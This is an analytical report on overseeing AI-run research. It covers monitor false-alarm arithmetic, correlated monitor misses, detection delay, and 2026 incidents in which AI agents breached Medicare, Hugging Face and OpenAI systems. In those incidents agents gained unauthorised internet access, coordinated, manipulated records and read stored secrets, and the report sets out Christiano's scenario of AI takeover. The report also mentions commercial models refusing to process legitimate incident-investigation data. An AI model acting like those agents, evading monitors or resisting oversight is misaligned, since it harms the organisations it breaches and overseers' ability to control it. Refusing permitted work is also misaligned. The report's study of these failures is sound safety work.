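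Staff can also find problems without any alarm, for example by noticing strange results or reading old code during related work. Anthropic's April report calls this an important form of monitoring because employees "do not blindly trust" the model and usually review its work. If staff read less, this safeguard weakens too, so automated monitoring cannot simply replace human review.

An alarm is also little help to someone who doesn't understand the work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useless to a person who can't tell when to press it. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on research tasks. They compare auditing after the fact, which reconstructs what an agent did, with real-time monitoring, which gives people a chance to notice a failure during the work.

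The formal rules are narrower than these practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to the company's released models, but to internal deployments only in some cases.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It then raises 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are false. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff need about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour days on nothing else.

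If the agents then do ten times as much work and nothing else changes, all the numbers rise together.

| Per day | 1 million actions | 10 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 100 |
| Real alarms | 9 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Staff hours to check them | 168 | 1,682 |
| Harmful actions with no alarm | 1 | 10 |

Now suppose the company still has only 21 people to check alarms. They can check a tenth of them, and if they choose at random, they will find about 9 of the 100 harmful actions. The share of harmful actions they find has fallen from 90 per cent to about 9 per cent, even though the monitor is as accurate as before. To bring the total back to 1,009 alarms, the company would have to make the monitor's false-alarm rate about 11 times lower.

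Published figures suggest that the example, if anything, assumes too few false alarms. Anthropic's April report gives flag rates of 1.0 and 1.2 per cent for its two monitors on real internal traffic, about ten times the rate assumed here. Most of these flags were presumably false, because the behaviour Anthropic is worried about is much rarer. In its assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught certain kinds of unauthorised behaviour in fewer than 100 in a million completions. For Mythos Preview, the monitors found dishonesty about such behaviour, or attempts to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 2 in a million. The example's assumed rate of 10 in a million lies between these two figures. But both figures include only what the monitors caught, so the true rates could be higher.

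The 90 per cent catch rate is harder to assess, because Anthropic's results vary with the test. One monitor flagged 72 per cent of the artificial examples of misaligned reasoning in its test. The other flagged all the artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour in its test, but only five of seven real transcripts that staff had selected for recklessness or security risk. Seven is a very small sample, though real cases are a better guide.

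Companies can filter alarms automatically before a person sees them. At Anthropic, a second automated stage discards 95 per cent of the alarms from the monitor that reads prompts. A similar filter would cut the 1,009 alarms in the example to about 50, which one person could check in a day. When Anthropic hid five known bad transcripts in a day's traffic, the second stage kept four. If the filter in the example also kept 80 per cent of the real alarms, about 7 of the 10 harmful actions would still reach a person. One alarm in seven would then be real, so people would be much more likely to take the alarms seriously.

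The filter seems worth using, since it adds only two missed actions a day. But it was tested on only five transcripts, and the result is consistent with anywhere from about 30 per cent to nearly 100 per cent of real alarms getting through the filter. Anthropic also regularly updates the filters without measuring how many real alarms each new version loses.

Sampling involves a similar trade-off. A monitor that read only a quarter of the actions in the example would need 42 staff hours instead of 168, but would catch only about 2 of the 10 harmful actions. This is less of a problem if all 10 have the same cause, such as one model's bad habit. Each then has a 22.5 per cent chance of triggering an alarm, and the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. Once staff know about the habit, they can look for the other actions. Anthropic similarly argues that a model with a harmful tendency would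 probably act on it more than once and so leave evidence.

This is the best argument for monitoring after the fact, and it is a strong one when the harm is recoverable. Anthropic accepts that it does not help with actions that nobody can undo. The argument also assumes that each harmful action gives the monitor a fresh chance to catch the problem. If the monitor fails to recognise a certain kind of fault, it may miss the tenth example for the same reason it missed the first.

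### Monitors that miss the same things

A second monitor adds less protection if it tends to miss the same harmful actions as the first. If each monitor misses one harmful action in ten, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a hundred. But two monitors built from similar models may find the same cases difficult, because they have learned from much of the same data and may also follow similar instructions and read the same records.

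Let m1 and m2 be the two miss rates, and r the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the monitors always miss the same actions. Then:

P(both miss) = m1·m2 + r·sqrt(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The first term is the probability that both miss if their misses are independent. The second term is the covariance of their misses, which is the probability added by their tendency to miss the same things. It equals r times the product of the two misses' standard deviations, and a miss with probability m has standard deviation sqrt(m(1−m)).

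If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 10 out of 1,000 harmful actions would get past both. If r is 0.5, 55 would get past both, because the second monitor would miss 55 per cent of the actions that the first missed.

A weaker monitor can therefore be the better addition. If a company instead added one that missed 30 per cent of harmful actions, but for reasons unrelated to the first monitor's misses, the two together would miss only 3 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent when the second monitor is more accurate but similar to the first. A simple rule about which files an agent may open could be more useful as a second layer than another copy of a very good model.

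In April, Anthropic's two monitors and its AI code reviewer all ran on the same model, Opus 4.6. By August, according to ai.rud.is, the monitor that reads prompts had moved to the newer Opus 4.8. Both are Claude models, like the agents they monitor. A code reviewer and a monitor of agent activity read different material, which should make their misses less alike. But Anthropic's published tests mostly give detection rates for each monitor separately, and nobody can work out r from those rates.

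Anthropic also considered whether Claude models used as monitors might deliberately cover for another Claude model. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by methods that did not depend on a model's score. They did not find many important misses or any sign of deliberate tampering. This gives some reassurance about unintentional misses too. However, people can only recognise a miss if they can spot the problem themselves, and a fault that every Claude model finds hard to detect may also be hard for a tired researcher to detect.

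The claude.ai bugs give a rough idea of how much one layer adds to another. Human reviewers had missed all of them, and the AI reviewer would have missed about two-thirds. If the AI reviewer normally misses a much smaller share of bugs, then it tends to miss the same bugs people do, but Anthropic has not published its overall miss rate. Either way, a company should judge an extra layer by what it catches after the others have failed, which can be much less than it catches on its own.

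### Weaknesses in the organisation around the monitors

Layers can also fail together because the same organisation runs them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses. The team, from the University of Oxford, the nonprofit SaferAI and elsewhere, analysed a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human review, sandboxes and incident response, and asked what could still go wrong.

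The researchers used three methods that engineers developed for industries where accidents can happen without any part breaking. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks whether a plan for controlling a system is complete, including who is in charge of each control, what they may do, and what information comes back to them. Companies don't publish such a plan, so the researchers assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws.

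The main weakness they found was unclear responsibility. The published material covered monitoring and enforcement in some detail but often did not identify who performed a task, including who assessed catastrophic risk and who could pause or restrict an AI system. It described controls such as sandboxes and access rules, but not who keeps the underlying policies up to date. It also named someone who could expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it.

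Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) models the company as a chain of controllers, each giving orders and receiving feedback, and identifies orders that would be unsafe. An order can be unsafe because it comes too late, as when someone correctly decides to shut down an agent but only after the damage is done. The researchers trace such failures to slow decision procedures and to feedback that arrives late or not at all.

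The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), asks how a system could become unsafe through ordinary work, even if every control operates as designed. It produced four categories:

- Safeguards loosen together over time, because the same pressures act on all of them.
- A new model arrives before staff have adjusted the safeguards to it.
- Agents' work gradually becomes the standard for judging later work by agents.
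- Reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code judge the code less independently.

In the first category, correlated misses come from the people who manage the models rather than from the models themselves. One set of policies determines what an agent may do, what the monitor flags and how closely people review the result. If managers grant a few more exceptions, remove some noisy alarms and leave the review rules unchanged while the work multiplies, then permissions, monitoring and review all weaken at once. This can happen even if a company builds its monitors from completely different models.

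Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that any company has these weaknesses. They worked from public documents, so a missing name may only mean that the company has not published it. FRAM is a method for observing how people actually work, which nobody outside the companies could do here. The researchers used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they don't rank the results by likelihood or severity. OpenAI has since announced a deadline for responding to its most serious alarms, which addresses part of the concern about slow decisions. The list is best read as questions to ask a company, most of them about matters that testing the model alone could not reveal.

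### Events that nobody has defined

All the layers described here depend on someone deciding in advance what counts as a problem. A permission rule needs a list of forbidden actions. A monitor built from a language model can be more flexible, because it can detect forms of dishonesty its designers never imagined. But the designers still have to instruct it to look for dishonesty, and other people decide which of its alarms are important enough to send to a researcher.

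Such decisions can exclude real problems. Anthropic's monitors flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but a later filter kept both from reaching the researchers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter focuses on the risks that could lead to the worst outcomes, though it would have liked to see these incidents too.

New definitions often come from failures that have already happened. OpenAI says its long-running model did things during internal use that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found a similar lag in research on coding agents. The three most common kinds of failure in its 547 reports of problems from practice were largely absent from earlier papers. Companies may know about hazards that the literature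 doesn't cover, but they too have to learn about a hazard before they can set a monitor to look for it.

More capable systems can also be harder to monitor, as companies including Anthropic have reported. Better monitors would help with that, and with false alarms and correlated misses, but much less with hazards that involve no suspicious event. For example, an agent can follow every instruction and still produce a wrong result that looks reasonable, a model can gain an ability that no test measures, or a few people can make a major decision within their authority. In each case, the monitor may have a complete record and no reason to flag any of it.

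## Detection delay and what happens before a problem is found

People may still find a problem that no monitor flagged, in old records or through the damage it does, but this can take a long time. Detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and its discovery by someone able to act on it. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, it lasted weeks. Companies keep training and using models during the delay, so the problem may affect more capable systems by the time anyone deals with it.

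### From start to disclosure

Before a problem is disclosed, something has to raise an alarm, someone has to look at it, someone has to work out what it means, and someone with enough authority has to act. The alarm can be a monitor's flag or a colleague's remark that a result looks odd. The detection delay ends when a person who can act understands the problem, so it continues if nobody reads the alarm or if the only engineer who is worried has no power to stop the run. The company may not tell the people affected until much later.

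People who do research themselves often first notice a problem because something surprises them. If agents do the research instead, a monitor, a scheduled check or an outsider has to detect the problem, and a monitor only helps where the company runs it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

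After an alarm is raised, a staff member still has to read it. This delay grows as agents produce more alarms, most of them false, for the same number of staff. It also depends on the day of the week. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day.

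People need to know what normal work looks like to understand an alarm, and fewer people know this when agents do most of the work. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Someone who followed the experiments daily might have connected the two events, though passing on reports more reliably could have been enough.

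AI can also speed up this stage. Hugging Face used analysis agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to run an open model on its own computers.

Even people who understand an alarm may decide not to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to unauthorised communication between agents but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Such decisions are harder when the person on duty has not followed the work, and stopping disrupts more work when agents do most of a company's research. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules about who can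 stop a run and who can approve a restart.

A company may delay disclosure because it wants to establish the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave this reason to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. If nobody followed the work closely, the company has to reconstruct the facts from records. OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to review some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day. Kwon said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information.

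### A simple model of the delay

Suppose a company checks for a problem every T months and then needs L months to analyse the results. A problem that is equally likely to start at any time waits T/2 months on average for the next check. If it starts just after a check, it waits the full T months. Then:

average delay = T/2 + L

longest delay = T + L

With quarterly checks and a month of analysis, a problem stays hidden for 2.5 months on average and 4 months at most. An ability that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. If D is 4, the ability grows by a factor of about 1.5 during the average delay and 2 during the longest. The table gives the results for other schedules with the same doubling time.

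| Checks | Analysis | Average delay | Longest delay | Growth in ability (average / longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months | 1.5 / 2.0 times |
| Every month | 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months | 1.3 / 1.4 times |
| Every 3 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 5 months | 1.8 / 2.4 times |
| Continuous | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 1.4 / 1.4 times |

Automation could shorten the wait for a check while making the analysis slower. Suppose a company replaces its quarterly checks with continuous monitoring, but analysis takes two months instead of one because few people know the work. The longest delay falls from four months to two, but the average falls only from 2.5 months to two.

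The formulas assume that every check catches the problem. If each check catches it with probability p, and one miss does not make the next more likely, the average delay increases by T(1 − p)/p. For quarterly checks that catch the problem half the time, this adds three months. The average delay is then 5.5 months, during which the ability grows by a factor of about 2.6. The delay also has no upper limit, because any number of checks in a row could miss the problem.

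AI agents may also hide a problem. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) relays an account by Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, in which the agents in the July incident manipulated records as part of their cheating. If agents do this successfully, p falls.

Problems don't start at random times either. Many arrive with a new model, and if a company runs its quarterly check just before it starts using one internally, the model's faults will stay hidden for nearly the full four months. People sometimes find a problem between checks, which makes the real delay shorter than the formula's estimate, but this happens less often when fewer people follow the work.

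The growth figures describe the company's newest models and are based on the assumption that abilities increase steadily. They matter most when a fault carries over from one model to its successor, or when the company relies on a faulty check to decide what the successor may do. A fault confined to an old model does not become more dangerous just because the newer model is more capable.

### The incidents of 2026

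The companies and governments involved have given dates for several incidents in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems. The table shows separately when the company discovered each incident and when the incident was disclosed.

| Incident | Start | Discovery by the AI company | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | To the government on 10 September, to the public in late September |
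| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July, by OpenAI on 21 July |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's test of Gemini | May | By September | September |

#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model looked for answers to an evaluation in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed non-public statistics. OpenAI discovered the access in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review its records for other incidents. The review eventually covered work going back to November 2025.

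On 10 September OpenAI emailed a publicly available address at the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents tabled on 23 November, adds that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August. Officials saw the email on 11 September, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to tell the government.

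OpenAI noticed the breach first, and only because a different incident had prompted it to look. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The known consequences were limited, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records.

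#### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted detection system picked out the intrusion from routine security signals. According to Dubach's website, which summarises the company's later timeline, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and their access ended on 13 July. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

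Three days later, a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI did not say at that point what data the agents had accessed or for how long. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

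Agents in OpenAI's research environment first gained internet access without permission on 26 May, 46 days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. The detection delay was nine days measured from the attack, or 55 days measured from that first access. The longer figure is more useful for judging oversight, because a company that understood the problem in May or June could have prevented the attack.

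OpenAI had several chances to find the problem. After the sighting in late May and the alert on 27 June, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service on 4 July. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the service. These steps were reasonable, but nobody yet understood that the agents were working together and would look for another way out. The company resumed the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents were communicating and using the internet again.

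Axios reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, which investigated the attack with Redwood Research at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

The late discovery also harmed OpenAI. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, the agents spent six more days working their way into OpenAI's internal systems. They gained administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data.

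The company believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company tuned its monitors with hindsight. A page alone would also not have been enough, since staff received the alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. The new 30-minute rule for pausing work therefore matters at least as much as the faster alarm.

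Outsiders can check only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed signs in May and June comes from OpenAI, though the company had little to gain from inventing them.

#### Anthropic, Google and later findings

The other two incidents have only rough dates. In July, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches went back to April and that malicious code from one model had run on 15 systems. If the first breach happened in early April, Anthropic could have taken up to four months to discover it, or it could have known for some time before disclosing it. Google confirmed its May incident in September, and it too could have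 either discovered the incident late or known about it for some time.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing, but gives no dates. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended. The incidents affected at least five Australian government websites. Kwon said OpenAI knew of no other Australian cases at the time, but its review was still under way.

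### How a late discovery could become catastrophic

Paul Christiano used the July incident to argue that a similar failure could become irreversible. He leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world, and no person or government can stop them.

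Companies train models by rewarding high scores, and Christiano thinks this increasingly produces models that cheat, lie and manipulate people to get those scores. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. In July, agents trying to pass a test gained access nobody had given them and ended up in control of the computers that ran it. Christiano argues that an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course. The main differences are that the July agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

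According to 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news report on the first lecture, the speaker's central question was what would happen if the systems of 2028 failed in the same way. Such systems might prefer people to be distracted, or fewer people to be watching. They could take over one company, spread to others through the internet and recruit human allies, until people could no longer reverse the process.

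Christiano also expects a late response to be difficult. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he describes how a capable system could exploit disagreements between governments, companies and the public. If a government then tried to shut AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI or the government was at fault.

Paul Christiano doubts that people would discover a problem in time. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails". In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will then have to rely on AI to check other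 AI.

The detection-delay model shows how a delay that is harmless with one generation of models could be disastrous with the next, even if oversight gets no worse. Suppose today's agents would need 60 days of unnoticed access to put themselves beyond a company's control. A company that discovered the problem after 55 days would have five days left to act. If the agents' abilities doubled over the next four months, and this halved the time they needed, they would need only 30 days, and the same 55-day delay would be 25 days too long. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether today's agents could escape control at all.

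Christiano says his probabilities are personal judgements. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hopes it is much lower because companies will not go that fast. In September, according to Infobae, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. By mid-November, he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

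*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives an estimate of a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. Christiano's estimate partly reflects how fast he thinks AI research is speeding up. It is not a forecast of a takeover, because an AI with that power might never use it.

### Why the incidents may be less alarming

People found all of these incidents, and the known harm was small. Hugging Face shut out a large group of agents about two days after they entered its production systems, and OpenAI could still stop its evaluations once it understood what was happening. Christiano himself says that this and similar incidents have caused "very small-scale harms". With current systems, people have been able to recover even when they discovered a problem late.

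Most of the incidents also arose in testing, where companies often turn off protections to measure what a model can do. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during these evaluations. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. The July agents were therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI's released products behave, but they entered real organisations and were a fairly good guide to the risks of internal research, where human review is declining.

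The agents were also not united. Some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Many already had the answer they needed and kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, so the attack did not improve their scores. A deliberate bid for power is therefore an unlikely explanation of the July events. The delay is less reassuring, because OpenAI took weeks to understand a group of agents that often got in each other's way.

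People mainly disagree about whether more capable models would also have the ambition that current ones lack. Christiano expects that training for high scores could produce it, but the July incident provides no direct evidence of this, because the agents were trying to pass a test. Developers may also find ways to train it out, and OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It is also uncertain whether detection will speed up as fast as the models improve. Continuous monitoring and the 30-minute rule should considerably shorten the delay for the kind of incident OpenAI has already seen.

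Some critics point to financial incentives. Infobae cites a Gizmodo article noting that a sense of urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to leave the matter there. Christiano runs such an organisation, but he also sits on the committee that governs OpenAI's safety practices, so he probably knows more about them than most critics. Neither role shows whether his forecast is right.

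### What a handful of incidents can show

The incidents show that a serious problem can stay hidden for weeks at a company that has invested heavily in monitoring, and that the first signs can appear well before anyone with authority understands them. One well-documented case is enough to establish either point.

The incidents in the table cannot show how long a typical delay is. An incident that began in June and takes six months to find could not yet be in the table at the end of November, so the sample leaves out long delays among recent problems. The sample is also biased toward long delays, because OpenAI searched months of old records after the Hugging Face attack, and such a search turns up old incidents that would otherwise have remained hidden.

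The companies' disclosures also do not show how often such problems occur, because companies have not published how many comparable evaluations they ran, and one that searches harder will find more. OpenAI's long list of affected organisations may partly reflect the size of its review, so a company with fewer disclosures is not necessarily safer. There are also no comparable records from the years when people did most of the research, so it is unclear whether automation has made the delay longer. The best-documented delay, at OpenAI, had at least as much to do with poor communication between teams as with a shortage of people watching.

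All the incidents with known details were break-ins. A break-in has a victim who may notice it, and it leaves records on computers the AI company doesn't control. A script that silently drops the hard problems from a training set has no such victim. Problems like this could be much more common than break-ins and still not appear in any list of incidents.

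## Flawed research results that no alarm reports

A wrong research result can stay in use for months because it looks like a correct one. An undetected flaw is an error in code, data or results that passes every check and that people or agents then build on. Agents could sabotage research deliberately, but honest mistakes can do the same damage.

### How one flaw spreads

Suppose a company wants to know whether long worked solutions are worth keeping in its mathematics training data, since they take more computing power to train on. An agent trains one small model on all the solutions and another on only those shorter than a page, then tests both on 200 problems.

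| Problems solved | Trained on all solutions | Trained on short solutions only |
|---|---|---|
| 190 problems with short solutions | 171 | 175 |
| 10 problems with long solutions | 5 | 1 |
| All 200 problems | 176 (88%) | 176 (88%) |

The agent reports that both models scored 88 per cent and recommends dropping the long solutions to save money. Its conclusion is wrong, although its figures are correct. It had chosen problems whose answers a program could check easily, and very few of those need a long solution. The second model seems to have lost most of its ability to solve problems that do need one, but the overall score doesn't show it.

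The result passes every check because the code does what its description says and the agent has used only what it was allowed to. The research lead reads a summary showing two equal scores and a lower cost, and she accepts it. She did not pick the test problems, so she has no reason to suspect that few of them need long solutions.

The team then removes the long solutions from the training recipe, the list of data and settings for the next large model. That model does well on short problems but handles long arguments badly. The company's tests use the same kind of problems as the agent's tests, so they don't reveal the weakness.

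The company uses the new model internally to analyse experiments, and the model tends to accept the first plausible explanation. The model also grades candidate training data. It gives long solutions low marks because it can't follow them, so the next dataset contains even fewer long solutions. Correcting the original analysis would no longer be enough, because the model that prepares the data now has the same bias.

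The chain could break at any point. The small models' results might not carry over to the large one, another team might use harder test problems, or a user might complain. Most research mistakes probably do little harm for reasons like these. But catching a mistake in any of these ways requires someone to look at the problem differently from the agent, which is less likely if similar agents do most of the checking.

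### Two flaws that reached released models

A fairly harmless case at OpenAI followed part of this path. After GPT-5.1 launched, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of "Nerdy", an optional personality. A reward signal meant to favour good answers also favoured answers that mentioned goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that this happened in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its goblin mentions. Further training spread the habit to other modes.

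OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. Employees immediately noticed the references to goblins when they tested the new model in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

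Goblins are conspicuous, which helped employees notice the habit. If the reward had instead favoured answers that sounded slightly too confident, that habit could have spread in the same way, and it would have been much harder to notice.

An error at Anthropic was less visible and potentially more serious. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on the company's own reports. Anthropic had accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to the function that scores the model in training. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's monitors read this reasoning, so the error could have weakened a check the company relies on to find other problems.

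The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos. A separate, smaller error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process when it found that one.

People could have made either company's mistake without help from agents. The two cases are good evidence that a training flaw can pass from one model to the next before anyone finds it, but they don't show that automation makes such flaws more common.

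### Why repair may require retraining

An engineer can correct a faulty script in minutes by finding and changing the line that causes the problem, but she can't correct a trained model this way because the effects of a bad dataset mix with everything else the model has learned.

The easiest repair is an instruction like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.5, which can suppress a habit but can't give the model an ability it never acquired. The company can also train the model further on corrected examples, or retrain from a copy saved before the flaw entered. If the flaw was in the data from the beginning, no such copy exists, and the company may have to repeat the whole run.

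In the mathematics example, further training on long solutions might restore much of the missing ability. But the company would also have to find the analyses the model had cut short, the datasets it had graded and any later models trained on them. Good records of which model did each task would make this search easier, though someone would still have to redo the affected work.

How difficult and expensive a flaw is to repair therefore depends heavily on when someone finds it. Before the large training run, the research lead could have asked for a test with more long problems and had the answer within days. A year later, raising the same question might cast doubt on several models and hundreds of results, and the company would have a strong financial reason to settle for a partial repair.

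### How small error rates add up

Suppose each research result has a probability e of containing an undetected flaw, and a conclusion depends on n results. If flaws occur independently, all n results are sound with probability (1 − e)^n. Then:

P(at least one flaw) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If each result has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw and 100 results depend on one another, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With 10 results it would be about 10 per cent. To get the chance for 100 results down to 5 per cent, the company would have to reduce the chance of a flaw in each result from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

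A flaw does not always make the conclusion wrong. If only one flaw in ten is serious enough to matter, the chance that the 100 results contain a serious one is about 10 per cent. Later work may also expose some flaws before anyone relies on the conclusion. If it exposed half of them, the original 63 per cent chance would fall to about 39 per cent.

The formula also assumes that one flaw does not make another more likely. This is doubtful when copies of the same model do much of the work, because they may make the same mistake in many places. The table keeps the 1 per cent error rate and the 100 results but changes how the flaws cluster. In the second row, the results are in groups of ten that share a possible cause of error, such as a bad test set, so either all ten results in a group have the flaw or none do.

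| How flaws occur | Chance of at least one flaw | Average number of flawed results, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| In groups of 10 | 10% | 10 |
| In all 100 results at once | 1% | 100 |

The long-run average is one flawed result per project in all three rows. Correlation makes it more likely that a project has no flaws, but when there is a flaw, it affects much more of the work. It may also be harder to find, because researchers often discover an error when one result contradicts another, and results that share a flaw tend to agree. A second agent that checks the work may also overlook the flaw, in the same way that similar monitors miss the same things.

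In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to evidence about safety. They imagine that agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The papers may all depend on the same theory of how models behave, which would make them weaker evidence than they seem.

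Suppose the model is scheming and each of the ten papers has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that misleads all ten, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5 per cent. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would not reduce that minimum. A company could therefore combine ten careful papers and still be far too confident that the model is not scheming.

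### What experts found in agents' research

No frontier company has published an estimate of e for its own research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the kinds of flaws in agents' work. The researchers gave agents the central research questions of two human-written papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They then asked original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, to grade the results.

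Both original papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model normally receives. In the main runs, the agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

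The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

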